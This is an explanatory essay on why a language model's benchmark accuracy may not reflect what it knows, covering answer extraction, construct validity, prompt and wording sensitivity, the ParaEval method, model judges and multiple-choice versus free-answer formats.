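# Why a Language Model's Benchmark Accuracy May Not Measure What It Knows

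## What a benchmark score is and what it is taken to show

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed set of items, each a question with a reference answer. Evaluators give a model the questions, mark each response right or wrong, and report the share of correct responses as the model's accuracy. Two benchmarks that appear often in the research are MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act also names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

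Most readers take a benchmark score as a fact about the model. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) observes that researchers often do the same, reporting benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities. For example, they treat a good score on mathematics problems as an ability to reason mathematically. Whether this is justified depends on how evaluators arrived at the score and on what it means for a model to know something.

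### From one question to a score

Suppose an item reads: "A baker fills three trays with six rolls each. How many rolls are there?" The reference answer is 18.

Before a model receives a benchmark question, evaluation software places it in a prompt template, which is fixed text that may include instructions, a few solved examples and markers showing where the user's turn ends. The template can affect accuracy considerably. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the order of five solved examples, keeping the model and 1,000 MMLU questions the same. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five orders.

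The model then writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, up to a limit that the evaluator sets. For the problem about the baker's rolls, it might write a line of working and then the answer. If it reaches the limit before giving the answer, the response counts as wrong. Verma ran one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 test items of GSM8K and got 0.08% accuracy with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Eight tokens is clearly too few for a word problem, but even a more plausible limit of 256 cut off 59.2% of the responses and gave an accuracy of 51.55%.

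Next, a program has to find the answer in the model's response. The model may have written "18", "18.0" or "18 rolls in total", perhaps after several other numbers. To isolate the effect of this step, Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of GSM8K responses. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Taking the number after the marker that GSM8K uses for final answers gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "the answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked a number from the middle of the working.

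The software compares the extracted answer with the reference, usually by exact match after standardizing commas, units and similar details. When the extractor finds no answer, a common policy is to count the response as wrong. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reported that extraction failed on 97.99% of one small model's Korean responses and 13.33% of its English ones. The researchers argued that part of this gap reflected a real weakness in the model's Korean, since it had failed to follow a format instruction in that language. But the failure rate fell below 15% for every model after they improved the Korean extraction procedure, so most of those failures had come from the extractor.

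On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can skip the written response and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D. This works only if the software reads those probabilities at the position where the answer letter should appear. Verma found that, for one model on the same MMLU questions, three sound configurations gave accuracies between 75.20% and 77.20%, while a configuration that read the wrong position gave 21.10%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

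Last comes the average. With *n* items,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the extracted answer to item *i* matches the reference and 0 if it does not. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, writes the whole chain as nested functions: aggregation applied to extraction applied to generation. The model does its work in the innermost function, and even there the evaluator has chosen the prompt and the settings.

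The large swings above mostly come from mistakes that a careful evaluator would catch, and the three sound MMLU configurations gave scores within two points of each other. But neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often only two points apart, and published scores seldom come with enough detail to rule out such mistakes.

### From "scored 85%" to "knows the subject"

Suppose a model scores 85% on 1,000 medical questions. The score means that 850 of its responses matched the reference answers under one prompt template, one length limit and one rule for extracting answers. Any broader conclusion is an inference. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the general form of such inferences, in which a measurement and some assumptions together imply a conclusion. The main task in making one is to state the assumptions.

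If a model scores 85% on a benchmark, a modest conclusion is that it would also answer about 85% of new questions of the same kind correctly. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for drawing this conclusion. The items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be drawn independently from a single population of questions; and there must be enough of them. The last condition is easy to meet. With 1,000 independent items and a score of 85%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. The other two are harder to meet, and whether benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these items) is a good guide to generalized accuracy (expected performance on the wider population of similar items) depends on them.

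The claim "the model knows medicine" needs further premises. The questions have to cover medicine, including the parts that do not fit easily into an exam. Right answers have to come from medical knowledge, and wrong answers from the lack of it. If the speaker means knowledge that a doctor could rely on, the model also has to show it outside exam conditions. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate how broader claims need more support with a hypothetical system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That result is decent evidence that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because expert reasoning includes a great deal that contest problems do not require.

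An evaluator can observe textbook accuracy directly, but not mathematical reasoning or medical knowledge. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, which is something a test is meant to measure but that can be observed only through its effects. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the construct. The idea comes from psychological testing in the 1950s, when researchers wanted to measure traits such as personality and had no direct measurement to check their questionnaires against.

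Theorists disagree about whether validity is a property of a test or of an interpretation of its scores. On the first view, a test is valid if the construct it is meant to measure causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka are among those who hold the second view, which suits benchmarks better because the same GSM8K score can be good evidence about school arithmetic but poor evidence about logical reasoning.

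A confound is anything other than the construct that changes the score. If the construct is mathematical ability, the length limit and the extraction rule are confounds. The test items can introduce others. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a GSM8K problem requires reading comprehension and accurate arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. An evaluator can't measure a confound on one model and subtract it from every model's score, because its size can differ between models. When Verma compared letter probabilities with written answers on three model families, the gaps were 56, 12.6 and 1.6 points.

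### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists describe the gap between a score and an ability by distinguishing performance from competence, following the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts these terms to language models. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

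A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to models in only one direction, explaining away successes more readily than failures. One of their examples comes from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's work on grammar. Evaluators can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can check which string the model assigns a higher probability. The probability check often gives better results. Judging sentences is an extra demand on top of knowing the grammar, so a model can fail at it even when it knows the grammar.

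If competence means success under ideal conditions, a model's defender could blame any failure on the conditions. Millière and Rathkopf limit this excuse to extra demands that lower performance and are conceptually separate from the construct. Experiments can settle whether a demand lowers performance, but whether it is separate depends on how one defines the construct, which researchers dispute. For example, some models do well on letter-string analogies but stumble when the alphabet is scrambled. Critics concluded that these models lack a general capacity for analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Giving the models such a tool is a fair test of this reply, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that keeping track of positions is part of drawing the analogy.

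### What it could mean for a model to know a fact

Researchers have used "know" in several senses, even for a single fact. Early work credited a model with knowing a fact if it completed one sentence correctly, such as "The capital of Germany is". In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) show that this is a weak standard, because a model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". They compare five philosophical accounts of knowledge. On one, to know something is to hold a true belief along with whatever follows from it, so a model that knows which club a footballer plays for should also know the city. Another requires a justification. Both exclude lucky guesses, which accuracy counts as correct answers. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who preferred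 different definitions, so there is no agreed standard.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turn two of the possible senses into measurements. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and sampled eight responses to every question about each. A model *encodes* a fact if, given the passage that leads up to it, most of its gradable responses are right on at least one of two tasks. It *knows* the fact if most are right on every one of four questions, which vary the phrasing and also the direction. (From a band to the club where it first played, for example, and from the club back to the band.) In symbols, with $g(q)$ the share of correct responses to question $q$, $E$ the encoding tasks and $Q$ the four questions:

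$$\text{encodes: } \exists q \in E,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows: } \forall q \in Q,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

How much a model appears to know depends heavily on the standard used. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Across models, allowing such reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but could not recall without it.

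A third approach measures how the model ranks candidate answers, rather than what it writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and defines knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a model that orders five of them correctly scores 5/6. The ranking can use the model's output probabilities or a classifier trained to read correctness from the model's internal activity. On three small open-weight models, the internal ranking showed on average 40% more knowledge than the best ranking based on outputs, though the gap ranged from 14% for one model to 57% for another. In 9% of questions, the internal ranking placed the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

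It is debatable whether the model knows the answer in such a case. Something in the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but the researchers had to train a classifier on other questions to detect it. A user who sees only the text doesn't benefit from that distinction.

An ordinary benchmark phrases each item one way and often takes only one response. If each item tests a different fact and we ignore the randomness of single responses, a model that scores 85% gets at most 85% of the facts right under every fair phrasing, and at least 85% right under at least one fair phrasing. The gap between these two shares could be large, and the score does not measure it.

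### Goodhart's law, and a problem that comes before it

Critics of benchmarks often cite Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that an "observed statistical regularity" is likely to fall apart when policymakers put pressure on it as a means of control. He meant this as a humorous aside about monetary policy. Statistical relationships that governments relied on had broken down in the turmoil of the early 1970s. According to his later account, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities that policymakers had targeted.

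The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities and drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her subject was closer to benchmarks than Goodhart's was. She argued that the more people expect a certain examination result, the less it distinguishes one candidate from another.

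The 1975 wording of Goodhart's law is more useful here than the popular version because it mentions a regularity. For benchmarks, the regularity is that models with higher scores tend to know more. The law describes how this regularity can fail under pressure, which presupposes that it held in the first place. It may not have, because a score can be a poor proxy for knowledge before anyone has tried to raise it. For example, a short length limit was enough to ruin Verma's result on GSM8K, whether or not anyone had trained on the benchmark.

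Sometimes a benchmark score is weak evidence of what a model knows because of what the designers chose to test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, warns that automated grading favours abilities that are easy for a machine to score, which may then be tested in place of the ability of real interest. Optimisation is a separate problem, because developers who select data and methods by their effect on a benchmark can raise the score faster than they improve the model's knowledge.

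A model may have trained on a benchmark's questions, or the benchmark's format and answer-extraction rule may be faulty. People often confuse these two problems, which makes their remedies less effective. New, secret questions help with the first, but any faults in the format and extraction rule remain if those are reused. A better extraction rule doesn't correct for memorised answers.

### How well benchmark papers support their claims

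The most systematic evidence on how well benchmarks serve as proxies comes from a review by Bean and colleagues. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, which they had checked against human labels on 50 papers, reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, how it did so and what its creators claimed.

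| What the reviewers recorded | Share |
|---|---|
| Paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of benchmarks |
| Definition is contested | 47.8% of those definitions |
| Scoring uses exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% of benchmarks |
| Results come with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% of benchmarks |
| Paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of benchmarks |

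Taken together, the first two rows show that only about two benchmarks in five have a widely agreed definition. For the rest, it is hard to say what a score of 85% measures. The 16.0% figure matters most when people compare models, because without an estimate of uncertainty a reader cannot tell a small lead from noise.

These percentages are imprecise. One primary reviewer coded each paper, and agreement was modest on the 46 papers that got a second full review, with a mean kappa of 0.524 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A difference of a few points between categories therefore means little, though reviewer error could not plausibly turn 16% into a majority. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The reviewers judged only the papers, so a benchmark may still be good even if its creators never argued for its validity.

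Bean and colleagues call GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions. They add that contamination (benchmark items appearing in training data) has probably raised its scores over time, and they ask for more clarity when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

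## How the wording of questions and answers changes the score

Researchers measure how much a score depends on phrasing by rewording the questions and testing the model again. The rewording must preserve meaning, so that the correct answer and the information needed to find it stay the same. Negating a statement doesn't qualify, because it reverses the correct answer. If a model's accuracy falls after a meaning-preserving change, something other than harder questions caused the drop.

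### Typos, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 changes of this kind to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some changes added typos or extra spaces, deleted small words such as "of", or split and merged words. Others put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. A third group added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal. The rest were paraphrases by GPT-4o that changed the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

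The researchers checked whether the changes most likely to alter a question's meaning had preserved it. A model judge examined 2,400 altered questions and found five that had lost crucial information, for example because a split had broken up the phrase "greater than". Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time. But even answerable questions could look very strange. At the typo setting used in the main results, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, so the typo scores measure accuracy on badly garbled text, which few users would send.

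The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks when the prompt contains no solved examples, and how many percentage points that accuracy changes after three of the alterations.

| Model | Original wording | Typos | Paraphrase (new sentence structure) | Quotation marks around prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | −9.3 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
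| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | −8.5 | −0.6 | −16.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | −9.3 | −1.2 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −0.9 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | −7.1 | +2.4 | −10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | +1.8 | −21.6 |

The largest average drop is the 21.6 points in the bottom row, which the paper gives as about 21%. This drop is probably weak evidence about what the models know. When the prompt also contained solved examples, the same padding reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 10.7%. Guessing would give an accuracy of roughly 20–25% on these benchmarks, so many of the model's responses probably contained no answer that the software could extract.

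Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 differ most on paraphrases. Typos lowered both models' scores, but no paraphrase lowered Claude's by more than 0.4 points, while all three lowered GPT-5's by between 4.6 and 5.7. GPT-5 also lost at least 3.5 points under every other change except padding, even when the change only put spaces around punctuation marks, which suggests a cause that has little to do with paraphrasing. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning because many evaluators do so to save computation, and this setting probably understates what it can do.

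Paraphrases barely lowered the other models' scores and sometimes raised them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. It may have rewritten awkward questions in standard prose, or models may process text by other models more easily. Paraphrases written by people could lower scores more.

Some drops have a task-specific cause. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes cut the accuracy of Qwen3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken words from the prompt into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the code failed to run even if its logic was sound.

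Wording affects some models more than others, so it can change how a benchmark ranks them. A single wording change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two closely ranked models. This figure excludes Claude and GPT-5. The ranking by average score was more stable. Typos didn't change it, and quotation marks caused one swap, with Qwen3 8B falling below Qwen3 4B.

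An evaluator who tries to be fair by giving each model the prompt that suits it best needs a lot of data to find that prompt. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, compared 20 prompts on three small open-weight models, using five random subsets of the questions. For one of the models on MMLU, a different prompt scored highest on each subset of 200 questions.

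### Dividing the variation between items and wordings

A change in average accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers changed, because gains on some items can cancel losses on others. Romanou and colleagues therefore record whether a model gets each item right under each wording and split the variance of these results into parts due to the items and the wording.

Suppose a model answers ten items under many wordings. It gets six right under every wording, two under none, and two under half of the wordings. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings under which it gets item $i$ right, and $\bar p$ the average of these shares, which is the accuracy over all wordings. Then

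$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{items}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{wording}}$$

The accuracy is 0.70, so the total variance is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Only the two items that the model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others contribute to the variance due to wording. Each contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and dividing their sum by ten gives 0.05. The remaining 0.16 comes from stable differences between items. Wording therefore accounts for 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24%, of the variance.

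Another model might get seven of ten items right under every wording and the other three under none. Its accuracy would also be 0.70, but its wording share would be zero. The model whose answers change with the wording gets 60% of the items right under every wording and 80% right under at least one.

In the experiments, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and for more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These are shares of the variance, so a share of one half doesn't mean that half of the score is due to wording. In the example, 24% of the variance came from two items in ten. The shares also depend on which wording changes the researchers include, and harsher changes would raise them. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so any randomness in a model's responses counts as an effect of wording, and the reported shares are upper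 bounds.

Guessing also inflates the wording share. If a model knew nothing and guessed on four-option items, making a fresh guess for each new wording, every $p_i$ would be close to 0.25 and practically all the variance would count as wording. On MMLU and GPQA, wording accounted for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models have become about equally competent on these benchmarks, so sensitivity to wording is the main remaining difference between them. For GPQA, whose questions are very hard, guessing is at least as plausible an explanation. A large wording share therefore shows that many answers are unstable, but we can't tell from it whether the model knows a fact under some phrasings or never knew it.

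### When the score depends on how the answer is phrased

The wording of the answer options can affect the score even more directly than the wording of the question. In one common method, the evaluator gives the model the question, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer option, and takes the option with the highest total as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Developers often use this method during training because it takes little compute and works on models that can't yet follow instructions. Its weakness is that an option can be improbable either because it is false or because it is an unusual way to say something true.

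Measuring this weakness requires models that know the same things but are used to different phrasings. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tried to build such models in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*. They used a language model to translate a large English corpus into Spanish, then trained English and Spanish models from scratch, with one, three and eight billion parameters. Each language had its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and the two averaged about the same number of characters per token. To separate the effect of phrasing from that of language, the researchers also translated the Spanish text back into English and trained another one-billion-parameter model on the result.

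If benchmarks measured only knowledge, the English and Spanish models should have scored the same. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the smallest English model scored 71.6% under likelihood scoring and the smallest Spanish model scored 66.3%. When the models wrote their own answers, the English model scored 33.1% and the Spanish model 33.2%.

The two comparisons used different prompts as well as different scoring, so they don't cleanly show that likelihood scoring created the gap. The likelihood test gave both models an English template and no solved examples, while the written test gave each model five solved examples in its own language. The researchers' breakdown separates the effects of scoring and prompting.

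| Likelihood scoring on ARC-Easy | English model | Spanish model | Gap before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| English template, no examples | 71.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 |
| Template in the model's own language, no examples | 71.6% | 67.6% | 4.0 |
| Template in own language, five examples | 72.3% | 70.6% | 1.8 |
| The same, with several phrasings per option | 70.4% | 70.7% | −0.3 |

Changing the prompt removed about two-thirds of the original gap. That leaves 1.8 points for the phrasing of the answers to explain.

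The last row uses the researchers' proposed method, ParaEval. A language model writes five paraphrases of every option, including the distractors (the wrong options). The evaluator computes the log-likelihood of each version and keeps only the highest for each option. With $a_i^{(0)}$ as the original wording of option $i$ and $a_i^{(1)}, \dots, a_i^{(k)}$ as its paraphrases, the model's choice for question $q$ is

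$$\hat y = \arg\max_i \; \max_{0 \le j \le k} \; \log P\big(a_i^{(j)} \mid q\big).$$

For example, the correct answer to one question about identifying a mineral was "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". The small English model gave this a log-likelihood of −28.9, far below the −11.6 for "Weigh the mineral", so its answer counted as wrong. "Streak test", a paraphrase of the correct option, scored −10.6. No version of any distractor scored above −11.6, so the model's answer counted as correct under ParaEval.

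On MMLU, ParaEval cut the gap between the eight-billion-parameter English and Spanish models from 3.4 points to 0.4. The comparison within English is more convincing because the test language stays the same. On ARC-Easy, the model trained on back-translated text scored 2.3 points below the ordinary English model, and ParaEval reduced this gap to 0.1. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the back-translated model went from 4.4 points behind to 1.3 points ahead.

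Janeiro and colleagues also tried rewording only the correct option, which raised the small English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 72.3% to 79.9%. They see this as evidence that many errors come from mismatched phrasing, but giving the correct option six chances to score well and the others one chance each would raise accuracy even if the model knew nothing. On MMLU, the same procedure raised the model's accuracy from 33.3%, not far above chance, to 62.5%, which is more than it could plausibly have known. The researchers warn that paraphrasing only the correct option gives optimistic scores, and ParaEval avoids this by paraphrasing the distractors too.

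### Does the same training text give the same knowledge?

Janeiro and colleagues treat a smaller gap as a better measurement because they assume that the models know the same things. If the Spanish models knew less, the smaller gap under ParaEval would understate a real difference.

The translations were good but imperfect. Three language models rated 500 translated documents, giving them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and 4.4 for completeness. They found some cut-off text and overly literal translations of technical terms. Even a perfect translation would only guarantee that the models being compared had been given the same facts. How much a model learns from a text may also depend on how the text is written, and the Spanish models learned entirely from machine translations.

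Tests with written answers give mixed support for the assumption. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, the gap between the smallest models disappeared once the researchers used prompts in each model's language and accepted more versions of the correct answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the Spanish models still trailed by 4.4, 6.6 and 2.2 points at the three sizes after the same corrections. The researchers suspected their lists of acceptable answers were still incomplete. When they had a panel of three language models mark the responses instead, every gap on TriviaQA fell below two points.

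So the models probably knew about the same amount, but a real difference of a point or so could remain. That uncertainty matters because most of the gaps ParaEval closed were only a few points wide.

Researchers cannot make this assumption about models that other developers trained. Janeiro and colleagues applied ParaEval to several large open-weight models, and for Qwen2.5 72B the gap between English and Spanish scores on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, fell from 4.4 to 3.1 points. Nobody knows how much this model's knowledge differs between the two languages, so the new figure may be more accurate than the old one or less accurate.

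### Should only the likeliest phrasing count?

Janeiro and colleagues say they take the maximum because they want to find out whether a model knows a fact in any form. Averaging over paraphrases would be a stricter test of knowledge, because the model would have to favour the right answer however it is phrased. The choice of rule determines whether the Spanish model looks nearly equal to the English one or clearly worse. For the smallest models on ARC-Easy, the Spanish model trailed by an average of 2.3 points over three training runs with the original wording, 0.3 with the maximum and 4.8 with the mean.

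The mean, however, is sensitive to paraphrase length. The researchers asked for short, medium and long paraphrases, and a longer phrase usually has a lower total log-likelihood because it contains more tokens. A long paraphrase can therefore lower the mean for an option that the model otherwise favours.

Length also affects the maximum, but in the opposite direction. In one question about motion, the correct option, "the direction of the motion", had a log-likelihood of −7.2. A distractor, "the amount of distance traveled during motion", originally scored −20.8. Its paraphrase "distance traveled" scored −4.4, which made the distractor the model's answer. The paraphrase may have scored higher simply because it is short and familiar.

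The researchers replied to this objection that ParaEval picks the shortest option no more often than ordinary scoring does. They also pointed out that in about a quarter of the English items that went from right to wrong, the winning distractor was at least as long as the best version of the correct answer, but this means it was shorter in the other three-quarters. When they adjusted the scores for length, ParaEval reduced the gap on ARC-Easy from 4.3 points to 2.5 rather than closing it.

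The results also depend on which model writes the paraphrases. Claude's paraphrases cut the HellaSwag gap between the smallest English and Spanish models from 0.8 points to −0.3, while Gemini's left it at 0.8. And a paraphrase can change what an item tests. One replaced the description of a procedure with its name, "streak test", which a model could recognise without knowing what the test involves.

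Despite these problems, ParaEval shows that the phrasing of answer options can create a gap of a few points between models with very similar knowledge. It is less convincing as a way to measure the true gap.

### Rigid scoring as an explanation

Earlier studies reported greater sensitivity to prompts. Janeiro and colleagues cite 2023 work by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, in which formatting choices changed accuracy by up to 76 points. That figure comes from an earlier generation of models, and there is now a good argument that scoring methods caused many of the large changes in accuracy.

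In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make this argument. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and option labels but not the questions. They scored the results in the usual ways, such as by comparing likelihoods or counting the words an answer shared with the reference. They then had a second language model decide whether each written response matched the reference answer.

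With likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with a model judge. Rankings also varied less between templates with the judge. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

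These results don't show that benchmarks need model judges. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues changed both the scoring method and the way models answered, since the models wrote answers for the judge but not for the likelihood method. A careful rule for extracting the chosen option from the written answers might have worked just as well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional scoring software could recognise equivalent algebraic expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both).

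Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation, but their human annotators still found answers that changed between right and wrong depending on the template. The annotators marked a model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were consistently right or consistently wrong for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA questions. Random sampling can't explain the changes, because the models picked the most likely token at each step.

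A model's average accuracy can stay steady even when its individual answers change with the wording. In the earlier example, suppose the model gets one wavering item right under half of the wordings and the other right under the other half. Its accuracy is then exactly 70% under every wording, yet wording still accounts for 24% of the variance. Hua and colleagues mainly measured how far the average moves, while Romanou and colleagues' variance split measures how often individual answers change. A steady average can reassure someone comparing models, but it is little help in determining whether a model knows a particular fact.

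### Model judges are sensitive to wording too

Rewording a model judge's own prompt might change its verdicts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested this in *JudgeSense* with 25 judges and 880 items, after withdrawing an earlier version that had faulty items. They gave each judge the same item under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". They also repeated the instructions unchanged, since a judge's verdict can vary even when the prompt is identical. They measured the effect of rewording as the drop in agreement beyond this baseline.

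Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five. It lowered agreement by 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Much of the drop for coherence comes from the five-point scale, which leaves more room for small disagreements. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high and low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points.

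These results show that Hua and colleagues can't assume their judge is neutral. But none of the four tasks involves comparing an answer with a reference, which is easier than deciding from scratch whether a statement is true. Their judge agreed closely with the human annotators overall (a kappa of 0.92), and a different judge model gave almost the same accuracies on ARC-Challenge. They did not reword the judge's instructions, so we don't know how much rewording would affect marking against a reference. If it changed the verdict on 5% of answers, a model's accuracy could move by at most five points, and by less if some changes cancelled others.

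### Which findings each explanation covers

Rigid scoring explains the large swings in Gemma 2's scores under likelihood scoring, and probably most of the gap between the English and Spanish models that remained after the prompts were made fair. Missed answers are also the most likely reason Llama 3.1 8B's score collapsed when its prompt was put in quotation marks.

It does not explain why human annotators found the same model right under one template and wrong under another. It also does not explain all of Claude's losses. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out every question where their software failed to extract an answer. Typos, deleted small words and extra spaces still lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. When Claude reasoned step by step first, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%, so reasoning reduced the loss only slightly. In these cases, the model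 chose different options. Because it answered more questions correctly when the text was clean, the lost points reflect trouble reading damaged text, or lucky guesses on the originals, more than missing knowledge.

The sensitivity of judges can affect any score that depends on a judge, including the steady averages that Hua and colleagues reported. It does not affect the multiple-choice results from Romanou and colleagues, who extracted the answers with a fixed rule.

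Padding the prompt cut Qwen3 32B's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.1% to 20.5%, one of the largest drops and still unexplained. Romanou and colleagues blame unstable reasoning, since they saw no obvious damage to the responses. But the starting score is suspiciously low, given that the much smaller Qwen3 8B reached 93.18% in Verma's tests. A poor extraction rule alone lowered accuracy by more than 35 points in those tests, so Romanou and colleagues' software may have been missing correct answers before they added the padding.

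## How answer format and scoring rules change the score

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because a program can mark them by comparing letters. But this format also changes the task, because the model only has to choose the right answer from a list instead of producing it. It may choose correctly because it knows the subject, or because the wrong options are implausible or one option looks different from the rest.

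Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, state the difference formally. Let $A_Q$ be the set of all correct answers to question $Q$. A model $F$ succeeds at producing an answer if

$$F(Q) \in A_Q,$$

and succeeds at choosing if it picks the correct option $a$ over the distractors $w_1, \dots, w_n$:

$$F(Q, \{a, w_1, \dots, w_n\}) = a.$$

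A model that can tell whether any given answer is correct can always pick the right option in a multiple-choice question by checking the options one at a time. But a model that can pick the right option can't necessarily judge a single answer, because when picking, it can rely on one of the options being right.

Multiple-choice options can raise a model's score a great deal. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave 27 models the same questions with and without options, and let them reason before answering in both cases. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options. OpenAI's o3 got 77.3% without them, while nearly all the reasoning models got more than 90% with them. Lucky guesses explain only part of this, because if o3 had guessed among four options on every question it got wrong, its score would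 have risen to only about 83%.

Grading may explain some of the remaining difference, since a fixed program graded the free answers and could have marked correct ones wrong. But the timing of the options also mattered. Multiple-choice accuracy remained a good indicator of free-answer accuracy when models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options.

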